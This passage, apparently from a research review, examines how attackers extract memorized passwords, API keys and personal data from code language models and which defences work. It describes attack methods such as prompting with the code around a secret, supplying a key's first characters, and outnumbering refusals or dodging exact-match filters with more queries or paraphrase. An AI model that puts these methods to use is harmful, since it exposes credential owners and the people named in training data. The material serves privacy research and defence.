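An attacker who has a fork or an older version of a file prompts the model with text that differs in places from the training text. To test how much such differences matter, Zhao and colleagues altered the code around API keys in five ways that don't change what the program does: editing comments, inserting code that never runs, changing the spacing, replacing expressions with equivalent ones, and renaming variables. They graded each alteration as weak, medium or strong. A strong renaming, for example, changed more than 70% of the names.

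The table gives the share of plausible candidates that were real keys:

| Provider | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.226 | 0.203 | 0.168 |
| Google | 0.240 | 0.201 | 0.193 |
| OpenRouter | 0.082 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Stripe | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.048 |
| OpenAI | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.023 |

The share of real keys fell by about a quarter for DeepSeek and a fifth for Google, and hardly changed for the rest. For OpenAI, the share may just have had little room to fall, since the models had memorized few of its keys. That doesn't explain the result for OpenRouter, where the same models output between 28 and 44 of 100 keys when prompted directly, but the share of real keys still fell by only 3%.

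The results varied widely between models and types of alteration. For DeepSeek keys, the standard deviation was between 0.07 and 0.10, larger than the drop. The measure is also a proportion, so it could stay the same while the number of recovered keys fell. Zhao and colleagues used small open models that they had fine-tuned on the keys, which probably makes memorization more robust than it would be for a key seen once in pretraining.

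Even the strong alterations kept the web address that a program calls, because changing it would change what the program does. The prompt therefore still identified the provider. In the billing file, the equivalent would be to rename `DB_HOST` but keep `db.kestrelbooks.example`. An attacker without the host name may be much worse off than one without any of the comments.

Missing text seems to hinder extraction more than changed style does, since gaps in the prompt sharply reduced extraction from Pythia. More and colleagues also put random text in front of an intact prompt, which caused no similar drop and extracted a few sequences that other prompts had missed. An attacker whose copy of a file has gaps may therefore do better with a short unbroken passage than with a long one that includes the gaps.

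### How much of the file?

Researchers can measure the value of the exact preceding text when the training corpus is public. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* did this for StarCoder2, using 1,000 passages of Java code that each occurred more than three times in its corpus. The researchers gave the model up to 250 tokens and checked whether it produced the next 50 exactly:

| Model | 100 tokens | 150 tokens | 200 tokens | 250 tokens |
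|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-3B | 38.9% | 43.2% | 46.2% | 48.3% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 39.5% | 45.2% | 48.5% | 49.8% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 45.5% | 50.6% | 53.6% | 54.9% |

Each further 50 tokens helped less than the last. For the largest model, they added 5.1 percentage points, then 3.0, then 1.3.

Prompt length can matter far more below 100 tokens. *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* (Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen, 2024) collected 1,000 Python passages that CodeGen-2B-Mono completed correctly from 100 tokens. Given only the last 50 of those tokens, the model completed 30.3% of the passages. This somewhat overstates the drop, because the sample left out any passages that the model could complete only from the shorter prompt.

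A short prompt may fail to extract a passage even though the model has memorized it. Al-Kaswan and colleagues note that the same text can occur in the training data with several continuations, and that the model may reproduce a different one than the test checks for. A longer prompt helps to single out a particular file.

The length of the known code is only a rough guide to how much it helps. The billing file has four lines before the password, perhaps 50 tokens, which would put it at the weak end of these tests. But those lines contain the bookseller's domain, which occurs in very few places, so they identify the file much more precisely than 200 tokens of a standard licence would.

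A real attacker usually can't choose how much of the training text they know. Chen and Shokri (2026), in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, treat the known text as whatever the attacker happens to have, such as a partly leaked document or one with the personal details redacted. They gave Pythia-6.9B everything but the last ten tokens of 1,000 training sequences from each of seven sources. The model reproduced more than 40% of the endings from GitHub, compared with an average of 10.5% across all the sources.

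A password is closer to ten tokens long than 50, so this test looks more relevant to the bookseller. However, Chen and Shokri count every exact match as memorized, and the last ten tokens of a piece of code can be a run of closing brackets. Part of GitHub's high figure probably comes from endings that, unlike a random password, are easy to predict.

### The first characters of the secret

The share of Codex outputs that looked like leaks rose from 0.1% to 26%, partly because the prompts included the start of the answer, sometimes only the letter `z` after the opening quotation mark.

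Most of that rise may not come from memorization. The letter in the prompt rules out an empty string and `123456`, so almost anything the model writes next will look like a password. Of the 225 outputs for passwords, PINs and tokens in the final test, reviewers confirmed two as leaks. Niu and colleagues don't give a separate count of confirmed leaks for prompts that contained the first characters.

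If the model has memorized the password, though, its beginning can be worth a great deal. In the earlier example, the model gave the first token of `vK7quarry19Tmz4` a probability of 0.08 and each of the other five at least 0.90. An attacker without the first token gets the whole password in about 5% of attempts. With the first token in the prompt, the chance is

0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 0.62.

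Nie and colleagues found that real API keys tend to follow this pattern. Chen and Shokri found many similar near misses in ordinary training text. In 18.7% of their sequences, the model ranked the correct token first in all but one or two of the ten positions. An attacker who happens to know the difficult token can recover the rest with little extra effort.

An attacker may not need access to the code to know or guess how a secret begins. The opening characters of many API keys are part of the provider's published format. For a password, an attacker could try all 62 letters and digits as the first character, which would take 62 times as many queries. Identifying the real password is harder. The attacker may end up with 62 convincing passwords, of which at most one is the bookseller's, and can't tell which if the model returns only text.

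### Copies

The number of copies in the training data can matter more than the length of the prompt. In another experiment, *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* describes fine-tuning StarCoder2 three times over on 20,000 Java files that it hadn't seen before. The researchers sorted passages from these files by how often they occurred and tested each with 100 tokens of preceding code:

| Occurrences | 3B model, before → after | 15B model, before → after |
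|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% → 4.9% | 2.3% → 7.5% |
| 2 | 6.5% → 23.7% | 7.5% → 35.2% |
| 3 | 12.2% → 45.1% | 12.7% → 54.4% |
| 4 or more | 26.3% → 63.1% | 30.0% → 60.9% |

The models could complete some passages before fine-tuning, mostly because they already knew the licences in them. The increase in completion rate after fine-tuning is therefore a better measure of what they memorized from it. For the 15B model, the increase was about 5 percentage points for passages that occurred once and 28 for those that occurred twice.

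Given 250 tokens of preceding code, the 15B model completed 88.8% of the passages that had four or more copies. The paper doesn't report whether a longer prompt would also help with a passage that occurs only once, the case that matters most to someone who has published a password in a single file.

Yang and colleagues found the same tendency in CodeParrot. The more often a memorized passage occurred in the training data, the more often it appeared in the model's outputs, with a rank correlation of 0.80 (1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly).

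The kind of code matters too. Given passages from its original corpus, StarCoder2-15B reproduced 81% of those that mainly held data, such as dictionaries of names and values, but only 35% of those that contained program logic. Al-Kaswan and colleagues saw a similar difference in other models. A settings file is in the more exposed group. The passages tested on StarCoder2-15B all had several copies, so the 81% doesn't apply to a file that nobody copied.

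### Later training

Even knowing the exact file may help less if the model has since trained on other data. Given 100 tokens of preceding code, StarCoder2-15B at first reproduced 45.5% of the passages from its original corpus. It reproduced 14.5% after one round of fine-tuning on other Java code and 15.5% after three. The drop after three rounds is 30 percentage points, or about two-thirds of the extractable passages, though the paper describes it as a loss of 30% of them.

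A longer prompt of 250 tokens recovered part of the loss, and the fine-tuned model reproduced 23.5%. About 29% of the passages that mainly held data were still extractable, compared with 12% of the licences.

Further training on code also reduced how much ordinary text the CodeGen models reproduced. The largest one reproduced 78% of a set of text passages at first, 35% after training on several programming languages, and 22% after more training on Python. Meanwhile, the share of Python test passages that the smaller CodeGen-2B reproduced rose from 8% to 20% and then 30%. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that it may have been trained on the same Python files in all three phases.

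A commercial model also goes through several phases of training, so an attacker could prompt it with an accurate copy of an old file and get nothing. The string may still be recoverable. Both studies took only the most likely token at each step, so they would miss a password if one of its tokens had dropped to second most likely, but repeated queries might still produce it.

### The best-known code is also the best memorized

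Models memorize widely copied code more easily, and attackers are more likely to have it. Each copy is another chance for a model to train on the code and another place for an attacker to find it, even after the owner has deleted the original.

Suppose that public code contains 1,000 secrets, of which 900 occur in one file each and 100 in three files each. For any one file, an attacker has a 20% chance of holding the code around the secret but not the secret itself. Suppose also that the model completes 5.2% of the secrets that occur once and 41.7% of those that occur three times. These rates are how much fine-tuning increased StarCoder2-15B's completion of Java passages with the same numbers of occurrences.

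| | In one file | In three files |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets | 900 | 100 |
| The attacker holds the surrounding code for | 180 | 49 |
| The model completes | 5.2% | 41.7% |
| Secrets extracted | 9 | 20 |

The attacker extracts 13% of the secrets whose surrounding code they have. If they had the surrounding code for all 1,000 secrets, they would extract about 9%. The rate for secrets that appear in only one file is 5.2%. Secrets copied into more than one file are a tenth of the total but about two-thirds of those extracted.

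A study that takes its prompts from files that are easy to find on GitHub has the same bias. It tests the code an attacker is most likely to have, so it fairly measures the danger from that attacker but overstates the risk to someone whose file nobody copied. The studies of StarCoder2's original corpus and CodeGen made the bias stronger by selecting only passages with several copies.

A popular fork is therefore worse for the bookseller than a long settings file. The fork makes the password easier for the model to memorize and the text before it easier for the attacker to obtain. Some public copy is also more likely to still contain the password, in which case the attacker can read it there without using a model.

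## What does the model reveal that a search of public code does not?

An attacker who can read a password in public code doesn't need the model, and this objection applies to nearly all the evidence of leaks. Niu et al. and Ge et al. count a leak only if they find the string in public code, so every leak they confirm was on GitHub when they looked. Their attacker also starts with some of the training code. Niu et al. even defend the ethics of their test by noting that Codex's training data was "in principle accessible to anyone". If so, the model has revealed nothing new, and anyone who wants private data would do better to search GitHub.

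For credentials with a fixed format, this objection is very strong. To build their test, Huang and colleagues first collected 900 files containing keys from GitHub, and about half of Copilot's 200 matches were keys they had just removed from those files. The other matches fitted the same formats, so further searching could have found them too. Anyone able to run this experiment already had more keys than it produced. Exposed keys are also common. Huang and colleagues cite a 2019 survey that found credentials in more than 100,000 repositories and thousands of new ones every day.

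### Searching for the prompts

Personal details are harder to search for, because a street address or a diagnosis has no standard opening characters. To compare their attack with a search, Niu and colleagues searched GitHub for the prompts behind their 43 leaks, read the top results, and found personal information for 9 of the 43. They conclude that their attack found roughly five times as much as the search.

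The comparison shows that searching for the words in a prompt often doesn't lead straight to the private string, as several of the searches returned thousands of results. Once the model has output the string, searching for it leads to the file in one step. A model can therefore work as an index to public code for someone who doesn't know what to search for.

The comparison doesn't show that a model finds more than a search does, because the researchers searched only for prompts that had already made Codex leak something. That left about 469 prompts unsearched, if each leak came from a different prompt. If those searches had succeeded as often as the first 43, searching for all 512 prompts would have found personal information for about 107, more than twice the model's total. Even a success rate of about 7% on the remaining prompts would have matched the model's total.

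Reading only the top results also limited what the search found. Software could scan thousands of files for anything that looks like a phone number. A real searcher would also choose better search terms than a prompt written for a code model. But Niu and colleagues don't say whether the nine searches found the same details that Codex revealed, so the searches may have missed some of them.

A fairer test would give both methods the same targets and the same budget. For example, one team could search GitHub for the details of 100 people, spending an hour on each, while another team spent an hour on each of the same people querying the model.

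### Files that are no longer public

A model may have memorized a file that a search can no longer find. This matters less if the file was only deleted from the latest version of a repository, because Git, the software that GitHub is built around, saves each change as a *commit* and keeps the old versions.

| What the bookseller does after training | Where an outsider may still find the password |
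|---|---|
| Deletes the password from the current file | In the repository's history |
| Rewrites the history to remove the old commit | In earlier forks and downloads, or on GitHub itself for anyone who has the commit's identifier |
| Deletes the repository or makes it private | In any public forks |
| Does the same when nobody has made a copy | Possibly only in an archive or in the model |

An old commit can stay reachable for as long as a fork contains it, or until GitHub clears its stored copies. Software Heritage, the archive from which BigCode built its corpus, also keeps code after the owner has taken it down. So the model reveals more than a search only in the last case, and perhaps in the second if the attacker can't find the old commit.

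Still, today's public code is a poor copy of an old training corpus. To test the open model PolyCoder, Niu and colleagues tried to reassemble its training files from GitHub's history, using file signatures that the developer had published. They recovered only about 3%. They approximated the rest by rolling repositories back to about the date of collection, so the other 97% had not necessarily vanished, but the exact versions a model trained on can be hard to find.

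Niu and colleagues could confirm only strings with a public match, so it is still an inference that Codex leaks data from deleted files. The tests by Huang, Ge, Zhao and their colleagues had the same limit. A researcher could look for such leaks by saving public files, waiting until every public copy is gone, and then checking a model's outputs against the saved versions.

Deleted files probably matter more for personal data than for credentials, which an owner can replace. Personal data "cannot be easily deleted" from a model after training, according to the draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (July 2026) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. The EDPB also notes that people rarely delete what they publish online, which limits how often a model would be the only remaining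 source.

### Private code

If a model revealed code that had never been public, the objection that an attacker could search public code instead would fail completely. Providers do train on some users' code, and Niu and colleagues argue that a model that leaks data from public code is likely to leak it from private code too, but they had no private code to test this on.

The inference is reasonable, but the leak rates for public code can't be applied to private code, because private code usually has fewer copies in the corpus and an outsider rarely has the text around the secret.

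Some programmers believe Copilot has revealed private training data to them. Díaz Ferreyra, Gurupathi and colleagues (2026), in *Security Concerns in Generative AI Coding Assistants*, collected 14,253 comments about Copilot from Stack Overflow, Reddit and Hacker News, and analysed 383 that raised concerns about security, privacy or trust. Some Reddit users reported that Copilot had suggested corporate identifiers, configuration tokens or outdated internal logic. These anecdotes have other possible explanations. Copilot may have copied a token from another open file or made it up, or the "internal" code may once have been public.

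*Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Li and Wang, 2025) gives better evidence that data can leak without ever having been public, though it studies a different kind of data, the pairs of instructions and responses that companies use for fine-tuning. The attacker has part of one half of a pair, such as 25%, 50% or 75% of its words, and tries to recover the other half. The method compares the fine-tuned model with a base model, looks for points where an answer may have departed from the original text, and picks the continuation most likely to come from the fine-tuning data.

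This method reconstructed the data 9.96% better on average than direct prompting, and it generally worked better when the attacker knew more of the text. It needs token probabilities, which 13 of the 14 providers that Li and Wang checked offered or planned to offer at the time.

These results show that keeping a dataset private doesn't by itself prevent extraction. They are much weaker evidence that an attacker could extract a password that appeared once in a customer's coding session, because models memorize small fine-tuning datasets more readily. A planted string would be more direct evidence. If a customer put such a string in a private project whose sessions the provider may use for training, and a later model produced it without web access, no public copy could explain the output.

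### Details that nobody asked for

GitHub's search shows Mara Ellwood's phone number only to someone who types a relevant query. A code model might write it into a test file for a programmer who has never heard of her. This exposes her number to people who would never have found it themselves, though it doesn't give an attacker anything new.

The evidence from commercial models is stronger. Most of the confirmed Codex leaks involved someone other than the subject of the prompt. Ge and colleagues got real people's details out of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 by asking for unit tests.

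However, both teams wrote their prompts to draw out personal data, so their results don't show how often the models reveal it in ordinary work. To measure that, a researcher would need a large sample of everyday requests, most of which have nothing to do with personal data. Even a tiny rate could affect many people, because so many programmers use these models.

### Facts from several places

A model might also combine details from separate files. One repository could give Mara's name and employer, and another her user name and home town. The EDPB warns that models could infer additional information about people from their training data. A combination of facts can identify someone even when the separate facts don't. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), also a draft, gives the example of a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person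 does both.

The tests on commercial code models don't demonstrate that a model can combine details about one person from several sources. Ge and colleagues found outputs with several connected details about one person, but a model could have memorized those as a single record from one file. Niu and colleagues looked for evidence that tied a targeted leak to one source, so their procedure wasn't suited to confirming a profile assembled from several.

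Models may also not combine facts reliably. Codex often gave one person's details when the prompt was about another, and a model that makes this mistake could attach a stranger's diagnosis to Mara's name. That would also harm her, but the harm would come from a false record rather than a leak. A coding agent with web access could build a more accurate profile by looking up each fact, but it wouldn't need to have memorized any of them.

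### Contextual integrity

Revealing information about a person through a model may wrong them even if anyone could have found it. Niu and colleagues make this argument about indirect leaks, using the theory of *contextual integrity* that Helen Nissenbaum set out in a 2004 law review article. The theory holds that each social setting has norms about what information belongs there and how it may travel, and that breaking those norms violates privacy even if the information was never secret. For example, a patient expects a doctor to share test results with a specialist, but not with the patient's employer.

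To judge a flow of information, one asks whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is and on what terms it passes. For the email address in the billing file, the answers might be:

| | In the code comment | In a model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Mara | Mara |
| Sender | Mara | The provider's service |
| Recipient | People reading the billing code | Anyone whose prompt brings it out |
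| Kind of information | Work email address | Work email address |
| Terms | For questions about the billing settings | None |

Mara arguably accepted wider terms when she put her address in a public repository, but that argument doesn't apply to a customer whose record a developer uploaded as test data, because the customer didn't publish anything. The upload already broke the terms on which the customer gave the bookseller their details, and the model exposes them to still more people.

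In other cases, a model that repeats the information along with the code does what the programmer wanted. Programmers put their names and addresses in copyright notices so that people who reuse the code will credit them, and many open-source licences require users to keep the notice.

Niu and colleagues checked whether the leaked information was valid and whom it belonged to. Judging whether a leak breached contextual integrity also requires knowing how the information got into the file and what the person expected, so the number of confirmed leaks doesn't measure the number of breaches. The theory can't show whether an attacker could have found the data elsewhere, but it explains why that wouldn't settle whether the leak was harmless.

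The EDPB takes a similar position on consent in its draft. It states that people who put their data on an open web page have not thereby agreed to let others scrape it, and it recognises their interest in controlling data they published for another purpose.

### Why realism matters in law

In the EU, much depends on whether a model counts as anonymous, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to anonymous information. The Irish regulator asked the EDPB how to decide this for AI models. In its answer, the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the board rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. For a model to qualify, two likelihoods must be "insignificant" for every person in the training data:

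- that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model;
- that someone could obtain it through queries, intentionally or not.

Regulators have to consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the provider or anyone else, taking into account the cost, the time, the available technology and any additional information the person could get. An attacker's assumed access and knowledge are therefore part of the legal evidence. If an attacker can obtain Mara's address with a dollar's worth of queries and a public file, a provider will find it hard to call the likelihood of extraction insignificant. An attack that requires an unpublished file from the bookseller's servers is weaker evidence about what outsiders can do.

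The EDPB also distinguishes between a publicly available model, which an unknown number of people may attack by unknown methods, and one that only a company's employees can use. Regulators may accept less testing for the employee-only model.

The EDPB's draft anonymisation guidelines, which cover data of all kinds, support counting public code among the attacker's resources. The EDPB interprets "means" broadly enough to include a web search or hiring someone with the necessary skills. It lists cybercriminals among the people a company may have to consider, and warns against assuming that nobody would be motivated to try. A ban in a contract doesn't count as a legal prohibition, so a provider couldn't rely on its terms of service alone. Even a legal prohibition carries little weight if there is evidence that people are likely to ignore it.

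The guidelines take account of the EU Court of Justice's ruling in *EDPS v SRB*. The Maltese regulator's notice *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (IDPC, 2026) gives the ruling's date as September 4, 2025. The ruling, which didn't concern an AI model, confirmed that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. A provider that sells the public access to its model therefore has to consider whether its customers could identify someone, as well as whether its own staff could.

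Under this test, "it was already on GitHub" is a weak defence. The EDPB treats public availability as one factor in deciding what people could reasonably expect, along with a site's privacy settings and whether they knew their data was online. Those expectations help to determine whether the provider had a lawful basis for using the data, but public availability doesn't make the model anonymous. A leak can therefore help to bring a model under the GDPR even if the leaked data is useless to a thief.

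The result can affect whether a model trained unlawfully on personal data can later be used lawfully. If the provider can show that the model is anonymous and that running it involves no personal data, the EDPB considers that the earlier breach should not affect the model's later use. If the model retains personal data, regulators must decide case by case whether the breach also makes later use unlawful.

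These are regulators' interpretations, and courts may disagree. Both sets of July 2026 guidelines could still change. According to the EDPB, public consultation on the scraping draft closed only on October 30.

The test also protects Mara more than her employer. Her email address is personal data, but a company's database password usually isn't, so a model could reproduce `vK7quarry19Tmz4` on request and still count as anonymous.

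## Which defences work against this attacker?

Data protection law does little to protect the bookseller's password, so its safety depends mostly on technical defences. Model developers can remove private strings from the training corpus, limit how much a model learns from any one file, or restrict what the service returns. After a leak, the owner can also cancel the password, which is the only one of these measures that works completely.

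### Cleaning the corpus

A model can't memorize a string it never trains on, so the best time to catch a password is before training. GitHub's secret scanning searches repositories for strings that look like credentials and warns the repository owners, but it only helps if they act on the warning. Niu and colleagues credit the scanning for the low rate at which they found Codex leaked secrets. They didn't test this explanation, and the rate may also have been low because Codex tended to write dummy values when a prompt asked for a password.

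Model developers can also run a detector over the corpus and replace whatever it finds. BigCode built its own, StarPII, because neither search patterns nor existing commercial software worked well enough, according to *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023). *StarCoder* (2023), which describes the predecessor of StarCoder2, explains how. BigCode paid 1,399 people in 35 countries to label personal data in 12,000 files of about 50 lines each, then trained the detector on their labels. In the table, "found" is the share of labelled items that a method detected, and "correct" is the share of its detections that were right:

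| Type of data | Search patterns: found | Search patterns: correct | StarPII: found | StarPII: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 97.5% | 96.2% | 98.9% | 97.7% |
| IP address | 87.7% | 71.3% | 93.9% | 90.1% |
| Key | 49.2% | 3.6% | 80.8% | 62.4% |

StarPII greatly improved the detection of keys but still missed about one in five. If, as before, 53,000 of the files StarCoder2 trained on contained a working secret, a detector with this miss rate would leave the secrets in about 10,000 of them. It would also overwrite about six harmless strings for every ten real keys, which slightly damages the code the model learns from.

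The *Governance Card* gives StarPII a single score of 90% on F1, a measure that combines the two rates. This score hides the detector's weakness on keys, where F1 was 70%, because the test files contained 1,742 email addresses and only 118 keys. An earlier version of the detector scored 73% on passwords and 59% on user names, which it often confused with parts of file paths.

The detector may do worse on ordinary code. BigCode used existing detection tools to pick out 7,100 of the files, so that the sample would contain enough keys and IP addresses. Keys that such tools can recognise are therefore probably more common in the sample than in a random set of files. The human labels also contained errors. In the 300 files BigCode checked, the annotators had caught 91% of the keys, and 22% of the strings they had labelled as keys were something else.

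Developers may also fail to search every source for every type of data. For StarCoder2, Lozhkov and colleagues looked for passwords in source code, pull requests, issues and Stack Overflow posts. In documentation, they looked only for names, keys and email addresses, so a password in a setup guide would have stayed in the training data.

Newer detectors also miss names. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) tested several on the narratives that prosecutors read when deciding whether to charge someone. OpenAI's Privacy Filter missed at least one name in 66.6% of cases. GABRIEL, another OpenAI tool, missed at least one in 22.8% when it used GPT-5.4. These texts aren't code, and the paper was comparing the tools with its own. Counting cases with a missed name also makes a detector look worse than counting the missed names. A detector that catches 95% of names would still miss at least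 one in 64% of documents with 20 names, if its errors were independent.

### Removing copies

Deduplication makes memorization less likely by reducing the number of copies of the password in the corpus, but it doesn't remove the password entirely. More and colleagues found that Pythia models trained on deduplicated data leaked less than those trained on ordinary data. However, an attacker who combined different prompts, model sizes and training stages could extract as much from the deduplicated models as the best single attack extracted from the ordinary ones. The comparison slightly understates the benefit of deduplication because both sets of models trained for the same number of steps, so the deduplicated ones went through their smaller corpus about one and a half times.

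Deduplicating whole files also leaves some copies of a secret in place. If the bookseller's password appears in both the billing file and an unrelated backup script, the two files are too different to count as duplicates. BigCode ran out of time to deduplicate the Git commits in StarCoder's training data, so the corpus could contain both a file with a password and the commit that later removed it.

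BigCode also gave JSON and YAML files little weight in StarCoder's training, which may have protected secrets by accident. After deduplication, the corpus held 338 GB of JSON and 28 GB of YAML, but BigCode gave each format the weight of only 1 GB so that the model would learn the formats without using computing power to memorize the data in them. This probably kept many credentials in settings files out of training without having to detect them. It also means the model sees fewer examples of real settings files.

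### Limiting what the model learns

Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can change the finished model. Let *D* and *D*′ be two training sets that differ in a single record, and let *M* be a training procedure that includes some randomness. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of outcomes *O*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *O*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *O*] + δ

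A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger privacy. The δ is a small allowance for cases in which the main limit fails.

Suppose *D* contains the billing file and *D*′ doesn't. In the earlier example, a model that hadn't trained on the file produced the password with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ per attempt. With ε = 4, e^ε is about 55, so training on the file can raise this probability to at most 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, plus δ. A typical δ is 10⁻⁵, which is far larger, so the guarantee limits the probability to about one in 100,000.

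The guarantee weakens quickly if the password is in several records. Applying the inequality once for each copy gives a limit of about 3% for three copies and more than 100% for four, which is no limit. Differential privacy therefore works best after deduplication.

The usual way to train a model under this guarantee is called DP-SGD. Each training step has four parts:

1. Compute the gradient separately for each example in a batch.
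2. Scale down any gradient that exceeds a set size, so that no example has too much influence.
3. Average the gradients and add random noise.
4. Use the result to update the weights.

Separate gradients take more computing power, and the noise makes the model worse. This is a particular problem for code because a single wrong token can stop a program from running.

*PrivCode* tries to reduce this damage with two models. A small model trains on the private code with DP-SGD and then writes synthetic programs. Software discards the programs that don't run or don't match their instructions. A larger model then trains on the rest without noise. It never trains on the private code, so the guarantee still holds.

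The researchers counted how many of their five planted secrets each model revealed. Without noise, four models leaked an average of 15% of the secrets when each appeared five times, 65% when it appeared ten times and 75% when it appeared 100 times. With noise at ε = 4, none of the models leaked any.

This protection covers the code but not the instructions paired with it, which *PrivCode* treats as public. But a company's instructions might quote a customer's record or a piece of internal code. When a follow-up, *PrivCode++* (2026), planted secrets in the instructions, the code or both, the original method leaked up to 40% of them. The new method generates code without using the private instructions as prompts, and it leaked nothing in any of the tests.

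The table shows the cost in code quality. The figures are the average percentage of tasks that the four models solved at the first attempt, on three standard programming tests:

| Test | Ordinary fine-tuning | DP-SGD on the larger model | *PrivCode* | *PrivCode++* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 64.8 | 48.3 | 54.3 | 52.0 |
| MBPP | 71.3 | 59.6 | 71.0 | 64.6 |
| BigCodeBench | 33.7 | 25.1 | 26.1 | 22.0 |

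*PrivCode* loses almost nothing on MBPP, which has relatively simple tasks, but about ten points on HumanEval and nearly a quarter of the score on BigCodeBench. Protecting the instructions as well lowers scores by another two to six points.

The zero leak rates are encouraging, but they come from only five secrets. *PrivCode* also prompted the models with ordinary programming tasks, not with the exact text that came before each secret, so it didn't test an attacker with a cleaned-up copy of the file. The formal guarantee doesn't explain the zeros, because with a δ of 10⁻⁵ it sets no limit on leakage of a secret that appears five or more times.

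### Private code in an editor

JetBrains, which makes programming editors, tested differential privacy by fine-tuning Mellum, a code completion model with 4 billion parameters, on its internal repositories (Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues, 2026, *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy*). The researchers measured privacy by membership inference, with an attacker who could see token probabilities and had the original public model for comparison.

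| | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | With differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's AUC (0.5 is chance) | – | 0.901 | 0.606 |
| Overlap with the correct code (ChrF++) | 69.3 | 75.3 | 74.8 |
| Rating by another language model (0 to 1) | 0.676 | 0.753 | 0.730 |
| Longest run of matching lines (score) | 0.532 | 0.643 | 0.613 |

The private model kept 92% of the improvement in overlap and about 70% of the improvement on the other two measures. Grigorenko and colleagues call the loss of quality statistically insignificant. This is plausible for overlap, but the loss on the other two measures is several times larger than the published margins of error.

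Their ε was about 30, and e³⁰ is roughly 10 trillion. The guarantee gives no protection to a birth date, which a model could guess correctly once in 29,220 attempts. It still limits the risk to the bookseller's password, because 10 trillion times 10⁻¹⁸ is only about one in 100,000, before adding δ. A weak guarantee can therefore protect a long random string in a single record even when it doesn't protect data that is easy to guess.

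Grigorenko and colleagues didn't test extraction. They also trained their private model on 80,000 examples and the ordinary one on 8 million, so some of the fall in the attacker's AUC may come from the difference in training data. Training an ordinary model on the same 80,000 examples would have separated this effect from the effect of private training.

Differential privacy looks practical for fine-tuning, though it noticeably reduces the model's quality. Using it in pretraining is much harder. Grigorenko and colleagues call the first billion-parameter language model pretrained this way a recent breakthrough, but it was a general model, not one for code.

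### Blocking matches with public code

A provider can compare each output with an index of public code and suppress any match. GitHub Copilot offered such a filter when Niu and colleagues did their tests. The filter stops the model from copying a long function word for word, but it also blocks some common code that programmers may legitimately want.

Such a filter protects functions better than passwords because it only blocks matches of at least a set length. With a 50-token minimum, the model can still output a six-token password if the surrounding code differs from the original. Lowering the minimum to six tokens would block a great deal of ordinary code.

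Small changes can also defeat a filter that blocks exact copies. Ippolito and colleagues argued this in 2022 in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*. As Niu and colleagues summarise it, models can reproduce memorized content in paraphrase, so the absence of exact copies doesn't show that private data is safe.

More et al. compared 500-token outputs from general language models with the training data, and found that counting near copies with 95% similarity as well as exact matches doubled the extraction rate. In a passage of that length, 25 evenly spaced changes would leave no exact run longer than 19 tokens. A filter that required 50 consecutive matching tokens would miss the passage, even though nearly all of the text, perhaps including somebody's address, was unchanged.

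Indirect leaks can also get through, since Mara's name followed by Idris's number matches no text in the training file. Niu and colleagues attribute the many indirect leaks from Codex to such a filter. It's unclear whether any filter was active in their test, though, because the one they cite is a Copilot setting and they queried Codex through OpenAI's API.

Some credentials have a fixed format, and a provider could block every string in that format, whether or not it occurs in public code. Programmers would lose little, since generated code shouldn't contain a working key. Passwords have no such format, so this wouldn't help the bookseller.

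### Refusals and missing probabilities

Refusals reduce leaks only to the extent that they reduce the number of answers. In the audit by Ge and colleagues, the GPT models refused an average of 39.3% of requests and the DeepSeek models 30.9%, although the counts for individual models imply somewhat lower averages. Reviewers still confirmed leaks from every model. If the refused requests were no more likely to leak than the others, an attacker could offset a 39.3% refusal rate by sending about 1.65 times as many queries.

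The models refused most often when the data sounded sensitive:

| Type of data | Tests the GPT models refused | Confirmed leaks per GPT model |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card | 58% | 2.0 |
| Password | 30% | 12.7 |
| User name | 12% | 27.7 |

The leak counts aren't directly comparable, because the audit ran 200 tests for credit cards and 800 for each of the other two types. Still, refusals offer little protection for details that seem harmless out of context. They also hinder honest users, who often need realistic test data.

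Withholding log probabilities makes it harder for an attacker to tell a real key from an invented one, but it doesn't stop the model from writing the key. Zhao and colleagues recovered many keys from text alone, though mainly from models fine-tuned on those keys. Withholding log probabilities also deprives honest developers of a useful measure of the model's confidence.

None of these restrictions on output protects a model with public weights.

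### Cancelling a key

Once a service cancels a key, its servers stop accepting it, so the key is useless even if the model still produces it. This protects against any attacker, whichever model or copy of the file the key came from, including attackers who never use a language model.

After cancelling a key, the owner has to replace it in every program that uses it, and missing one may cause an outage. Cancelling the key also doesn't undo anything an attacker has already done with it. The new key has to be unrelated to the old one. If a bookseller changes `vK7quarry19Tmz4` to `vK8quarry20Tmz4`, an attacker who has the old key could easily guess the new one.

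### Unlearning and opt-outs

Personal data needs a different remedy, *unlearning*, which means changing a trained model so that it stops producing particular content, without retraining it from scratch. One common method is to train the model a little further so that it is less likely to produce the unwanted string, while trying to preserve its performance on other code. *Scrub It Out!* applies unlearning to sensitive data in code models.

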